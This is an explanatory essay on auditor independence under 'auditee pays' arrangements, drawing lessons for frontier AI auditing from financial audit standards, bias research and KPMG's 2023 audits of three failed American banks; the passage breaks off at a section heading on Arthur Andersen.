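# Can auditors paid by AI companies be trusted? Lessons from financial audits and other paid assessments

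## What an audit promises and why the payer matters

In an audit, an outsider checks a firm's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion to others. The best-known kind is the financial audit. American law requires every publicly traded company to have an outside accounting firm examine its accounts, and the company chooses and pays that firm. Who does the checking varies by field. Private parties check the safety of children's toys, for instance, while public agencies inspect nursing homes.

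Auditing of artificial intelligence (AI) is still at an early stage. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make claims about the safety and security of their systems that outsiders mostly can't check without confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, verify these claims with deep access to non-public information. In "market-based auditing", private assessors compete for such work and developers usually pay for it. An arrangement in which the assessed firm pays the assessor, and usually also chooses it, is called "auditee pays".

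An assessor that depends on the assessed firm for income may judge it too leniently. Brundage and colleagues share this worry. They want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Critics also point to finance, where three American banks failed in 2023 soon after the accounting firm KPMG had given them clean reports. How far such a case counts against the auditor depends on what the auditor had promised, which is less than many people suppose.

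### Clean opinions and going-concern warnings

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator Congress set up in 2002, makes the rules for auditors. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the standard for the auditor's report, an auditor who gives a clean opinion (formally "unqualified") states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results under the accounting rules that apply to it. "Material" means important enough to matter to an investor. The auditor must add that the accounts are management's responsibility and that the audit examined evidence "on a test basis", which in practice means by sampling. The audit aims for reasonable assurance, which PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

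An auditor who can't sign a clean opinion has three alternatives under PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017). The auditor can give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for a named matter, give an adverse opinion, which states that they are not fair, or disclaim any opinion. The auditor is assessing the accounts rather than the performance of the business, so a retailer that loses money every quarter can still get a clean opinion if it reports the losses accurately.

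A going-concern warning comes closer to a forecast. Accounts normally assume that the company will keep operating, and an auditor with "substantial doubt" about that must add a paragraph to the report that uses those words. PCAOB's *AS 2415* limits the period the auditor considers to one year beyond the date of the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, explains that management makes its own assessment for the year after the company issues the accounts. *AS 2415* doesn't require any procedures designed solely to find reasons for doubt, so the auditor relies on what the rest of the audit turns up, such as recurring losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer. The auditor then judges whether management's plans to borrow or sell assets will probably work.

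The PCAOB says the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events". An audit report without a warning is no assurance that the company will survive, and a collapse within the year does not in itself show that the auditor did a bad job.

Investors often take a clean opinion to promise more than it does. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe an expectation gap: the public believes that a company with a clean opinion is in no danger of failing soon, but healthy-looking companies sometimes collapse without warning. Auditors can use this gap to excuse bad work. But it also means that a company's collapse after a clean opinion is weak evidence against the auditor until someone has examined the audit.

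### Independence in fact and in appearance

A clean opinion is useful only if the auditor would have reported bad news. The PCAOB's general standard therefore requires auditors to be independent of the company "both in fact and in appearance". Auditors are independent in fact if they are capable of objective and impartial judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would believe they are.

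Regulators can't directly observe whether an auditor is biased, so they mostly police visible ties. In *The Concept of Independence in Accounting*, Cook (1950), then vice chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, told a meeting of accountants that any financial interest in a client, however small, should disqualify them. One large tie remained, because auditors were, in Cook's words, "hired and fired by management". He asked them to keep their minds free of bias anyway.

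Congress had heard the objection before it made audits compulsory in 1933. Senator Barkley suggested that government accountants might do the job better, and asked the accounting profession's witness who audited the auditors. "Our conscience", the witness replied. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still finds that answer inadequate. It argues in *Accounting's Big Lie* that an auditor whom the client chooses, pays and can dismiss is plainly dependent, and that the government should at least stop calling such auditors independent.

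Even the vocabulary of AI audits is unsettled. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a "third-party" auditor, while others would deny that this is external oversight at all, because of who pays. They advise ignoring the label and looking at how the audit is arranged.

### How dependence can bend a conclusion

The crudest way a client can pressure an auditor is to threaten dismissal. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that clients are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report, and an auditor who knows this has a reason to soften the next one. According to Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023), the accounting researcher Eric Lohwasser found more dismissals at companies whose earnings fell just short of analysts'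 forecasts, where a stricter auditor could have caused the miss.

An audit firm that reports a client's flaws may lose other clients as well as that one. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied what happens to audit firms that report flaws in clients' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep error and fraud out of the accounts. Quartz, citing a draft of the paper, reported that across 358 American audit firms and 13 years, client growth was 2.2% lower for each flaw a firm flagged. Accounts of the paper differ slightly on the number, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

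A client can also choose its auditor to get the conclusion it wants, a practice known as opinion shopping. This is hard to detect because nobody sees the opinion another auditor would have given. Researchers therefore use a company's characteristics to estimate how likely its present auditor and a new one would each be to issue a going-concern warning, then check whether the company chose the auditor less likely to issue one. Using this method, *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* found that distressed firms do avoid warnings by shopping. The American Accounting Association put the shoppers at 57% of the sample, counting both companies that stayed with a lenient auditor and those that left a strict one. Of the shoppers, 16% received a warning, compared with 28% of the other companies.

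That difference alone could mean only that the shoppers were healthier. The more damaging result is that shoppers' auditors failed to warn of more failures, mainly among clients that had switched. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019), however, found a different pattern among companies that moved between offices of one audit firm. These companies also avoided warnings, but those that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to pick offices with few false alarms. Some of them were probably looking for an accurate auditor.

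"Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", a *Harvard Business Review* article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, argues that the pressure on auditors need not be conscious. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, summarized the article as saying that crooked accountants are less of a danger than unconscious bias in accountants who fully intend to do things right. Because of this self-serving bias, people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and pick harder at the evidence against it, without realizing they are doing so. Accounting leaves plenty of room for this, since many entries are estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades.

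Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 professional auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases, chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an investor considering putting money into it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. Only a line in the instructions assigned these roles, and no money or real client was involved. The effect is modest, and when the auditors produced their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But the participants had good reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

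Two further experiments, with members of the public, tried to separate the effect of money from that of loyalty. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately gave the experimenters their own valuation. They earned a cash bonus if it was close to a panel of experts' valuation, which was $14 million. In the experiment that varied how advisers were paid, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. A flat fee, a share of the outcome and the hope of future business all produced much the same bias. The advisers also greatly underestimated their bias. Those on the buyer's side thought their role had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

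The participants' judgements favoured the person they worked for, whatever the pay scheme. This suggests that having the client pay auditors a flat fee would leave much of the bias in place. The sums were a few dollars and the groups were small, so the result doesn't show that money is harmless.

Bias can also build up over time. Moore and colleagues (2006) describe how this might happen. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly beyond what the rules allow, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was a mistake. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up together. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding, but it could explain how professionals come to do things that none of them would have done all at once.

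The client also holds the evidence. A financial auditor starts from accounts that management has prepared and mostly decides whether to accept them, and people accept someone else's slanted proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. AI assessors often have even less evidence to work from. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Even an honest assessor who gets one version of a model for one week can report only on what they saw of that version that week. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a seller of hiring software that the consulting firm ORCAA audited, as evidence that a company that controls publication can manipulate a hired consultant's work.

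### When leniency pays

Auditors can reasonably reply that leniency can ruin them. Investors value a clean opinion only as long as the auditor has a good reputation. University of Arkansas' *Study Finds ‘Big 4’ Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* describes firms weighing the wish to appease current clients against the need to protect their reputation, with the press acting as a check. Auditors also face legal liability. Cook reminded his audience that a grossly negligent accountant could owe damages to people who had relied on the accounts, and that the Securities Act of 1933 had widened this liability. A regulator that licenses auditors can also revoke their licences, and some proposals would license private AI verifiers too.

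Moore and colleagues accept that these threats are real but doubt that they are strong enough. An auditor has to deal with an angry client immediately, whereas a lawsuit is uncertain and would come much later. A 1995 law also reduced what an accounting firm can owe in a securities fraud case by tying its liability to its share of the blame. And a partner's interests can differ from the firm's, because the partner's career may depend on a single client. The evidence on consulting fees is less one-sided than critics imply, though. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which high fees seemed to bias auditors, but they also list several that dispute this.

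The disagreement is largely about quantities, so it helps to write it as an inequality. For an auditor who knows that an approval would be false, leniency pays when

q × V > p × L

Here q is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, and V is the value of keeping the client. The chance that someone traces the false approval to the auditor is p, and L is the auditor's resulting loss, including damages, fines and the departure of other clients.

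In an invented example, an auditor earns a margin of $2 million a year from a client and values each future year at 0.9 of the year before. The relationship is then worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, which adds up to 2 / (1 − 0.9), or $20 million. If q is 0.5, p is 2% and L is $200 million, leniency gains 0.5 × 20 = $10 million and costs 0.02 × 200 = $4 million. The auditor therefore gains $6 million on average by being lenient, even though exposure would cost ten times what the client is worth.

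If a regulator assigns the auditor and the client has no say, q could fall to zero. The left side would then be zero, and any real chance of a penalty would make leniency a net loss for the auditor, even if the client still paid the bill. In this model, payment does harm because the client can take it away, so a rule about who pays may achieve little if the client still chooses the auditor.

L can also fall if the law caps damages or the assessor is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes. If a small AI evaluation company has only $10 million to lose, the right side of the example shrinks from $4 million to $0.2 million, and leniency is profitable once a harsh report adds more than one percentage point to the chance of losing the client. Inspections make leniency less profitable by raising p. In the original example, the two sides are equal when p is 5%.

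The inequality leaves out well-meaning auditors, who believe their approval is correct and never make this calculation. Heavier penalties affect them only by making them more careful in general. The inequality also treats p as fixed, but a client that controls the evidence can lower p by keeping others from finding out.

### Rubber stamps, honest misses and narrow questions

When a company with a clean report collapses, people use "the audit failed" to describe very different events. The auditor may have given a rubber stamp, which is an approval without any check that could have led to a refusal. Or the auditor may have checked honestly and missed something, because the error was outside the sample or because someone had forged a document. Reasonable assurance allows for some misses of this second kind.

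An audit opinion can also be correct but address too narrow a question. For example, a supplier might read the loss-making retailer's clean opinion as proof that the retailer will pay its bills next year. Raji and colleagues give an example from AI. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed 100% accuracy across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Much of the legal trouble around Clearview concerned how it had obtained its images of faces, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

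Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client should reduce rubber-stamping, but it won't widen an audit question that is too narrow. Whoever sets the standard has to do that. Auditors who miss problems despite an honest effort need better methods and more evidence.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these has happened. The vast majority of financial audits end in a clean opinion, but that is weak evidence of rubber-stamping because companies often correct their accounts before the auditor signs. The auditor's working papers and any record of clients it has refused are better evidence. Even then, self-serving bias makes the distinction less clear, since an auditor who sincerely accepted a convenient estimate has made an honest mistake that dependence on the client helped to cause. Such a case bears on who should pay only if an auditor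 with nothing to lose by displeasing the client would have looked harder.

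## KPMG and the three American banks that failed in 2023

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave clean opinions to three American banks within a week in early 2023. It signed its report on Silicon Valley Bank, which served start-ups and their investors, on 24 February. It signed its report on First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy households, on 28 February, and its report on Signature Bank of New York, which lent against commercial property and took deposits from cryptocurrency firms, on 1 March. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, 14 days after KPMG signed its report. New York's regulator closed Signature on 12 March, 11 days after KPMG signed that bank's report. First Republic failed on 1 May.

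Most of what outsiders know about these audits comes from *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a minority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Staff working for the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, wrote it, so it gives one party's view and not the whole subcommittee's findings. They spent 28 months on it, obtained more than 400,000 pages of documents and interviewed ten KPMG auditors. The title comes from a chat message that one of those auditors sent a colleague. The staff take no position on whether KPMG broke auditing standards.

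### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank's deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, as investors poured money into start-ups. The bank put much of this money into Treasury and other government-backed bonds, mostly in 2021, when interest rates were very low. The bonds were almost certain to pay out in full, but their market price would fall if interest rates rose. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year, and new $100 bonds then start to pay $4 a year. A buyer will now offer only about $80 for the old bond. The bank still gets its $100 back if it holds the bond for the full ten years, but it loses about $20 if it has to sell now.

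American accounting rules let a bank keep such a loss out of its headline figures. A bank that intends and is able to keep a bond until it matures can classify it as "held to maturity" and record it at roughly what it paid. Bonds it might sell sooner are "available for sale" and go on the balance sheet at market value. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank recorded $91.3 billion of held-to-maturity bonds, 43% of its total assets. Their market value was $76.2 billion, an unrealised loss of $15.1 billion. The Financial Times noted that this was more than the bank had earned in three decades.

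If a bank sells some of the bonds it has classified this way before they mature, it generally has to reprice all the others at market value too. Silicon Valley Bank therefore couldn't sell a few of them to raise cash without recording the loss on all of them in its accounts.

Meanwhile, the start-ups were running short of money. Worldwide start-up funding fell by 35% in 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank's deposits shrank. The federal government insures deposits only up to $250,000, and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Insured customers can ignore rumours about a bank, but it can make sense for uninsured customers to withdraw their money just because others might. Those who withdraw early get everything back, while those who wait may have to share whatever remains after the bank has sold its bonds at a loss.

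On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold all its available-for-sale bonds and was trying to raise new capital. On the same day another Californian bank, Silvergate, said that it was closing. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March, more than a fifth of its deposits, and by the next morning had asked for another $100 billion, which the bank couldn't pay. The bank's bond losses made depositors want to leave, though the losses would have disappeared over time if the depositors had stayed.

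### What investors could have known

KPMG's report on Silicon Valley Bank approved the accounts and the bank's internal controls over financial reporting, and contained no going-concern warning. However, the accounts did show the loss on the bonds, as accounting academics Andrew Belnap and Patrick Badolato point out in Bloomberg Government's *Senate Report on SVB Fails to Recognize Accounting Illiteracy* (2025). The loss was in the footnotes, and the bonds' market value was also on the balance sheet itself. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been warning about the loss since January. KPMG's lead partner on the audit, Jack Pohlman, sent colleagues a newspaper article about it two days before the firm signed its report.

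Silicon Valley Bank had usually published its results for economic value of equity, but it left them out of its new annual report. This measure estimates how a change in interest rates would affect the value of everything a bank owns minus everything it owes. By December 2022, the bank had been in breach of its limit on the measure for six months. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found a draft of the report in KPMG's files with the deletion marked. The deleted passage showed a $4.7 billion loss to the bank's equity, and the subcommittee's staff found no sign that anyone at KPMG had asked why it had been removed.

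An auditor gives no opinion on this part of an annual report, but must read it and consider whether it is consistent with the accounts. Leaving out a figure doesn't contradict the accounts, so KPMG may have had no duty to object. Still, the deletion weakens the claim that investors had all the relevant facts.

### The going-concern checklist

The most damaging document in the Senate staff's report is a form that Pohlman signed on 23 February, the day before KPMG issued its opinion. The form listed 64 events or conditions that can threaten a company's survival, and KPMG's team answered "no" to all of them. A "yes" would only have required the team to write down why the condition did or didn't raise substantial doubt about the bank, not to issue a warning. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argues that at least six of the "no" answers were wrong, and KPMG disputes five of the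 six.

| Condition on KPMG's form | What the Senate staff point to | KPMG's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Significant deterioration in the value of assets that generate cash | The $15.1 billion fall in the value of the held-to-maturity bonds | The bonds still paid interest and would regain their value by maturity |
| Abrupt change in senior management for unknown reasons | The chief risk officer left in April 2022 and the post stayed empty for eight months | The change wasn't abrupt, because she stayed on as a consultant |
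| Significant operations exposed to volatile markets | The bank's dependence on start-ups and venture capital | In context, this didn't warrant a "yes" |
| Fundamental change in the industry within 12 months | The sharp downturn in venture capital and technology | "No" was appropriate in context |
| Regulatory inquiries into operations or financial reporting | Federal Reserve examinations, and a letter threatening enforcement action | "No" was correct in context |
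| Share price down more than 20% in 12 months | A fall of about 66% during 2022 | A "documentation error" |

Some of these are stronger than others. The item on management lists the chair, chief executive, finance chief and controller as examples, but not the risk officer, and Pohlman knew she had left because regulators had criticized her department. KPMG could also argue that the bank's industry was banking rather than venture capital.

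The answer on regulatory inquiries is much harder to defend. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank and one of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, had been examining the bank's risk management, and KPMG had told the Fed in January that it had received the resulting letters. The Senate staff made their own mistake about the share price. The prices they quote, $290.13 and $98.45, appear to be the later values of $100 invested in 2017, though the percentage fall is the same.

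In a separate paper, KPMG's team did discuss the bank's prospects. They noted the rapid rise in interest rates and wrote that the bank's customers were particularly vulnerable to the worsening economy. They then concluded that none of the factors that could indicate substantial doubt existed, because total assets had grown from $211.3 billion to $211.8 billion. This is a poor argument, because growth of about 0.2% is negligible and a bank can keep its assets steady by borrowing to replace the deposits it loses.

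A team that had honestly answered "yes" six times could still have concluded that the bank would survive the year, and the Senate staff concede that they can't say what a thorough analysis would have led to. But by answering "no" throughout, the team avoided having to write down arguments that a reviewer could have challenged. "Rubber stamp" is a fair description of this step, but not of the whole audit, on which more than 250 KPMG employees spent over 40,000 hours.

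KPMG took a similarly narrow view of the regulators' criticism. In April 2022, the Fed told the firm that the bank's risk management had "foundational weaknesses", and in May it ordered the bank to fix its internal audit department. KPMG decided that this didn't affect its own audit because it used none of that department's work as evidence. It reviewed 170 of the department's reports and concluded that none had a direct effect on the accounts. Pohlman told the Senate staff that KPMG hadn't relied on the department, though a senior manager on his team said it had for some tests. When KPMG presented its draft opinion to the board in January 2023, it listed ten regulatory challenges for the coming year, including climate and cryptocurrency but not rising interest rates.

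### Signature and First Republic

The concerns at Signature related more directly to its accounts. In July 2022, KPMG learned that a former executive had accused the bank of using inflated property values to make its loans look safer. Lenders measure this safety with the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan divided by the property's value.

Federal and state examiners had already criticised Signature for relying on appraisals from before the pandemic. In one example, a property's value had dropped from $25.7 million to $16 million, which raised the loan-to-value ratio from 57% to 92%. At the old valuation, the property could lose 43% of its value before it was worth less than the loan, but at the new one it could lose only 8%.

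KPMG relied on a law firm's investigation of the allegation and did not conduct its own. Signature had hired the law firm, which had previously handled litigation for the bank and gave KPMG only an oral summary of its findings. On that basis KPMG concluded that the allegation was unfounded. KPMG told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this was a "textbook example" of applying the standards. This defence has some merit, because the standards expect auditors to leave most judgements about illegality to lawyers. KPMG's notes of a meeting with regulators also record that the regulators were questioning the evidence for the valuations rather than the valuations themselves. But Signature had chosen both KPMG and the law firm, so the law firm's check was not independent of the bank either.

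KPMG also found four weaknesses in how Signature checked the prices and records of its investments, and told the board that the bank had fixed them by the end of the year. But KPMG's lead manager complained in messages that Signature didn't care about its deficiencies, and on the day KPMG signed he wrote that "investments was a complete mess". He later told the Senate staff that he fully stood by the conclusion that the bank had fixed the problem. KPMG says "mess" referred to the burden of documentation. Complaints like these are weak evidence of what the final working papers contain.

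Bad records did contribute to Signature's failure. During the weekend of the run, the bank tried to borrow from the Fed against its loans but couldn't quickly produce accurate documents about them. The Senate staff connect this with the weaknesses KPMG had found, but those concerned the bank's investments, not its loan files. The staff also criticize the auditor who tested Signature's blockchain payment system for being unable to explain how a distributed ledger differs from an ordinary one. This criticism is even weaker. The auditor's failure is embarrassing, but the system only moved dollars between Signature's own customers, so payments didn't change the bank's total deposits, and the accounts gave only that total.

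The complaint about First Republic mostly concerns the weeks after the audit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, later described First Republic as historically a "respected, well-run bank". The danger to First Republic became acute only when Silicon Valley Bank failed, after KPMG had signed the audit.

In April, First Republic sent KPMG a draft analysis of its ability to survive. The bank estimated that it would fail if it lost more than another $10 billion of deposits over the next year. It had lost about $100 billion in the first quarter. Two KPMG partners wrote more than 20 sceptical comments on the draft. The next day, the lead partner told the bank's board that the review was still "an open item", without mentioning their doubts. Three days later, the bank published its quarterly results without warning that it might not survive.

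KPMG had no duty to review that announcement. The partner says he would not have signed off on the full quarterly report, due on 9 May, unless the bank had revised its analysis. First Republic failed before he had to decide. The episode suggests that KPMG was reluctant to confront a client in trouble, but it gives little reason to doubt the opinion of 28 February.

### Ties between KPMG and the banks

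By 2023, KPMG had been Signature's auditor for 21 years and Silicon Valley Bank's for 28, and it had checked First Republic's accounts in all but three of the previous 34 years. It billed them nearly $20 million for the 2022 audits, including $10.9 million to Silicon Valley Bank. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted ten people in senior positions at the banks who had once worked for KPMG, including the chief executives of Signature and First Republic.

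Signature's chief risk officer had led KPMG's audit of the bank and signed the firm's opinion on the 2020 accounts three months before she joined the bank. For the next 17 months she kept an interest in KPMG's deferred pay plan, and the firm prepared her taxes for free. KPMG eventually noticed this breach of the independence rules, ended it, and concluded that it had not compromised the audit team's objectivity.

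Shared history can affect an auditor's judgement. The Senate staff cite a 2018 experiment in which 76% of auditors were willing to accept a client's position on a debatable accounting question if the client's finance chief had once worked at their firm. Among auditors who knew nothing about the finance chief's past, 39% were willing.

In January 2023, while KPMG was finishing its audit of Silicon Valley Bank, the audit committee of the bank's board decided to invite other firms to bid for the work. It had not done so since KPMG was appointed in 1994, and the committee's chair was concerned about how long the firm had held the job. Pohlman turned to the bank's executives for help. He told a colleague that the finance chief wanted to delay the bidding or talk the board out of it, and then met the finance chief for drinks at a country club. The chief executive told Pohlman that he had no issues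 with KPMG, and then suggested that the firm sponsor a women's cycling team linked to the bank for $3–4 million. KPMG's chief operating officer replied that the firm would like to discuss it. On 21 February, three days before KPMG signed its opinion, she joined a closed session of the audit committee without the chair's knowledge.

So KPMG was asking for favours from the managers whose accounts it was judging. It stood to lose the value of keeping the client, which is V in the previous section's inequality. But the committee hadn't turned against KPMG for being too strict, so it isn't clear that a harsher report would have made the loss more likely.

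The other two audits also count against the idea that KPMG went easy on Silicon Valley Bank to keep the account. At First Republic, KPMG's team likewise answered "no" to every item on the going-concern form. At Signature, the team answered "yes" once, about the controller's departure, and added a paragraph explaining why it didn't matter. The similar answers at all three banks look more like the firm's usual practice than a favour to one client. The Senate staff found no direct causal link between KPMG's relationships with the banks and its audit results.

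They nevertheless want Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, as many other countries do. The invented example in the previous section shows how this could help. The client in that example was worth $20 million to the auditor because the relationship could go on forever. Two years before a required change, it would be worth only $2 million + $1.8 million = $3.8 million. The expected gain from leniency would then be 0.5 × $3.8 million = $1.9 million, which is less than the expected penalty of $4 million. But rotation would make no difference to an auditor who sincerely believes that a bank's exposure to interest rates is outside the scope of an audit.

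### The case for KPMG

KPMG stands by all three opinions. In a statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Dismissed Red Flags at Regional Banks, Senate Review Finds* (2025), it called the Senate staff's report "misguided and erroneous" and noted that no other investigation had blamed the auditor. A KPMG spokesperson told the trade publication CFO Dive, "We audit to the standards, because that's our role in the financial system." The firm said that going further would undermine the regulators, managers and boards whose job is to limit a company's risks.

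The lead partners on the three audits all told the Senate staff that it wasn't their responsibility to assess a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy". This position is more reasonable than it sounds, because investors often want companies to take risks, and they can sell their shares if they dislike the risks a company reports. An auditor who could veto a strategy would act as a second board of directors, with no obvious qualifications for the job.

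Dan Goelzer, a former member of the board that regulates American auditors, also argues in Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) that "there are limits to what the auditor is responsible for" and that a clean opinion doesn't necessarily mean a company is "stable and fine". Belnap and Badolato go further in Bloomberg Government, arguing that the accounts showed the danger and investors failed to read them.

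KPMG applied this reasoning at another bank, Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of fake customer accounts to meet sales targets. KPMG later acknowledged that it had known of unethical and illegal conduct since 2013 but hadn't raised the matter because it saw no effect on the key controls over financial reporting. A consultant had put the fees from the unauthorised accounts at less than $5 million over five years, a trivial sum for a bank of that size. KPMG's judgement may well be right by an auditor's definition of "material", but few customers would guess that an auditor could know of widespread misconduct and still sign a clean opinion.

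The boundary between strategy and accounts is also less clear than KPMG suggests. A bank may record a bond at cost only if it can hold the bond to maturity, which depends on whether its depositors stay. To approve this treatment for $91.3 billion of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, KPMG therefore had to judge the risk that depositors would leave, as they did when the bank failed. It could reasonably have decided that the bank would be able to meet withdrawals by borrowing against the bonds instead of selling them, but it could not call the question irrelevant to the accounts. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank had failed, a KPMG partner wrote that First Republic's stated intention to hold its bonds to maturity would be "a hurdle" in that quarter's accounts.

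In August 2023, after the banks failed, the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission criticised auditors who focus on risks that directly affect financial reporting and disregard a company's broader problems. Bloomberg Government reported that a review by the audit regulator found that some bank auditors hadn't reconsidered their risk or going-concern assessments as market conditions changed. The review didn't name the firms.

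KPMG can also point to the Fed, whose examiners were slow to act even though Silicon Valley Bank had not hired them and could not dismiss them. The examiners could demand changes, which an auditor can't, and they had identified serious weaknesses by May 2022. In August 2022 they told the bank that they intended to take enforcement action, but they still hadn't done so when it failed seven months later. In its April 2023 review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic interest-rate and liquidity risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that bank regulators also acknowledged that they had often been too slow to identify and address the problems. KPMG says that regulators had assessed all three banks as unlikely to fail.

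Fear of losing a client can't explain the Fed's delay. An assessor can be independent of the firm it assesses and still be slow, or misjudge how urgent a problem is. The examiners at least treated the bank's poor risk management as their concern and put their criticism in writing, while KPMG read the same criticism and set it aside. That difference came more from what each was supposed to assess than from who was paying.

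### Inferring a bad audit from a collapse

Companies often collapse soon after receiving a clean opinion, even though each case looks damning. In a 2013 review of research on going-concern warnings, Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reported that roughly 40–50% of American public companies that went bankrupt had received no warning beforehand. Of the companies that did receive a warning, about 80–90% were still operating a year later.

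A hypothetical example shows how much a failure without warning should change one's opinion of the audit. Suppose 100 companies fail, 20 of them after bad audits. The auditors gave no warning in 80% of the bad audits and 40% of the good ones, so 16 companies failed without warning after bad audits and 32 after good ones. Someone who learns only that one of these companies failed without warning should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that its audit was bad from 20% to 16/48, or 33%.

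A collapse without warning is even weaker evidence of a bad audit when the company is a bank, because a run can destroy a bank that looked sound a month earlier. Suppose that good auditors of failed banks gave no warning in 90% of cases, and bad ones in 95%. The lack of a warning would then raise the probability that the audit was bad only from 20% to 21%.

The 14-day gap between KPMG's audit opinion and Silicon Valley Bank's failure doesn't mean much either. Companies whose financial year ends in December usually publish their audited accounts in February or March, so most banks that fail in March will have received an audit opinion shortly before. If the run on Silicon Valley Bank had begun in November, the same audit would have looked much less foolish. The Senate staff were right to concentrate on the working papers, which show careless going-concern work at the bank but don't show that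 a careful auditor would have issued a warning.

The threshold for a warning is high. The standards don't define "substantial doubt" as a specific probability, but many auditors take it to mean that the company will probably be unable to pay its debts when they come due. An auditor who thought a bank had a 20% chance of failing within a year would be very worried, but could still properly give no warning.

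A going-concern warning can also cause the failure it warns of. An ordinary company's suppliers may demand cash and its customers may go elsewhere after a warning, but this usually takes time, and most companies that receive one survive the year. A bank's uninsured depositors can withdraw their money within hours. Silicon Valley Bank expressed no doubt about its survival in its announcement of 8 March, but the announcement still started the run. If KPMG had published a warning on 24 February, the run would probably have begun then, and the warning would have seemed correct afterwards even if the bank could otherwise have survived.

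This gives bank auditors a reason to stay silent that has nothing to do with fees, and an auditor chosen and paid by the government would have it too. It also makes a clean opinion on a bank less informative, since depositors can't tell whether the auditor saw no danger or feared causing a panic. But Jim Cox, a law professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg Government that going-concern warnings are probably the main area in which accountants show "the total lack of a spine". He suggests that auditors list their reasons for expecting a company to survive, along with the weaknesses that could prove them wrong. If every bank's report contained such a list, an entry about uninsured deposits would cause less alarm than a rare and sudden warning.

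### Northern Rock and Lehman Brothers

People made similar complaints about auditors after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. PricewaterhouseCoopers gave Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, a clean opinion in early 2007. The bank financed most of its lending by borrowing on the financial markets rather than from savers. When those markets froze that summer, it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the main danger was how the bank funded itself, and its reliance on markets was publicly known.

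Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, is a more serious case for the auditor because it concerns the accounts themselves. Ernst & Young gave Lehman a clean opinion in January 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September. A court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, later described how Lehman had made its debts look smaller. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it exchanged bonds for cash, recorded the deal as a sale although it had agreed to buy the bonds back within days, and used the cash to pay off debt. This removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the 2007 financial year and about $50 billion in mid-2008. Valukas concluded that there were grounds for a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young. The firm maintained that the accounts had followed the rules, and in 2015 it paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general without admitting wrongdoing.

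Two British parliamentary inquiries into the auditors' role supported only a weaker claim than the common criticism that bank audits before 2008 were rubber stamps. In 2009, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found very little evidence that auditors had neglected their duties as the rules defined them, but it questioned how useful such audits were. A House of Lords committee was harsher in 2011, calling the auditors' defence complacent, but it allowed that they might have met their strictly legal obligations. These conclusions fit Northern Rock, where the audit addressed too narrow a question. There is real evidence against Lehman's auditor, but Lehman was one bank, and investigators examined it because it had failed. To show that rubber-stamping was common, someone would have to examine the working papers from many bank audits, including those of banks that survived, and count how often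 auditors made a bank change its accounts before signing.

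## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the regulator of auditors

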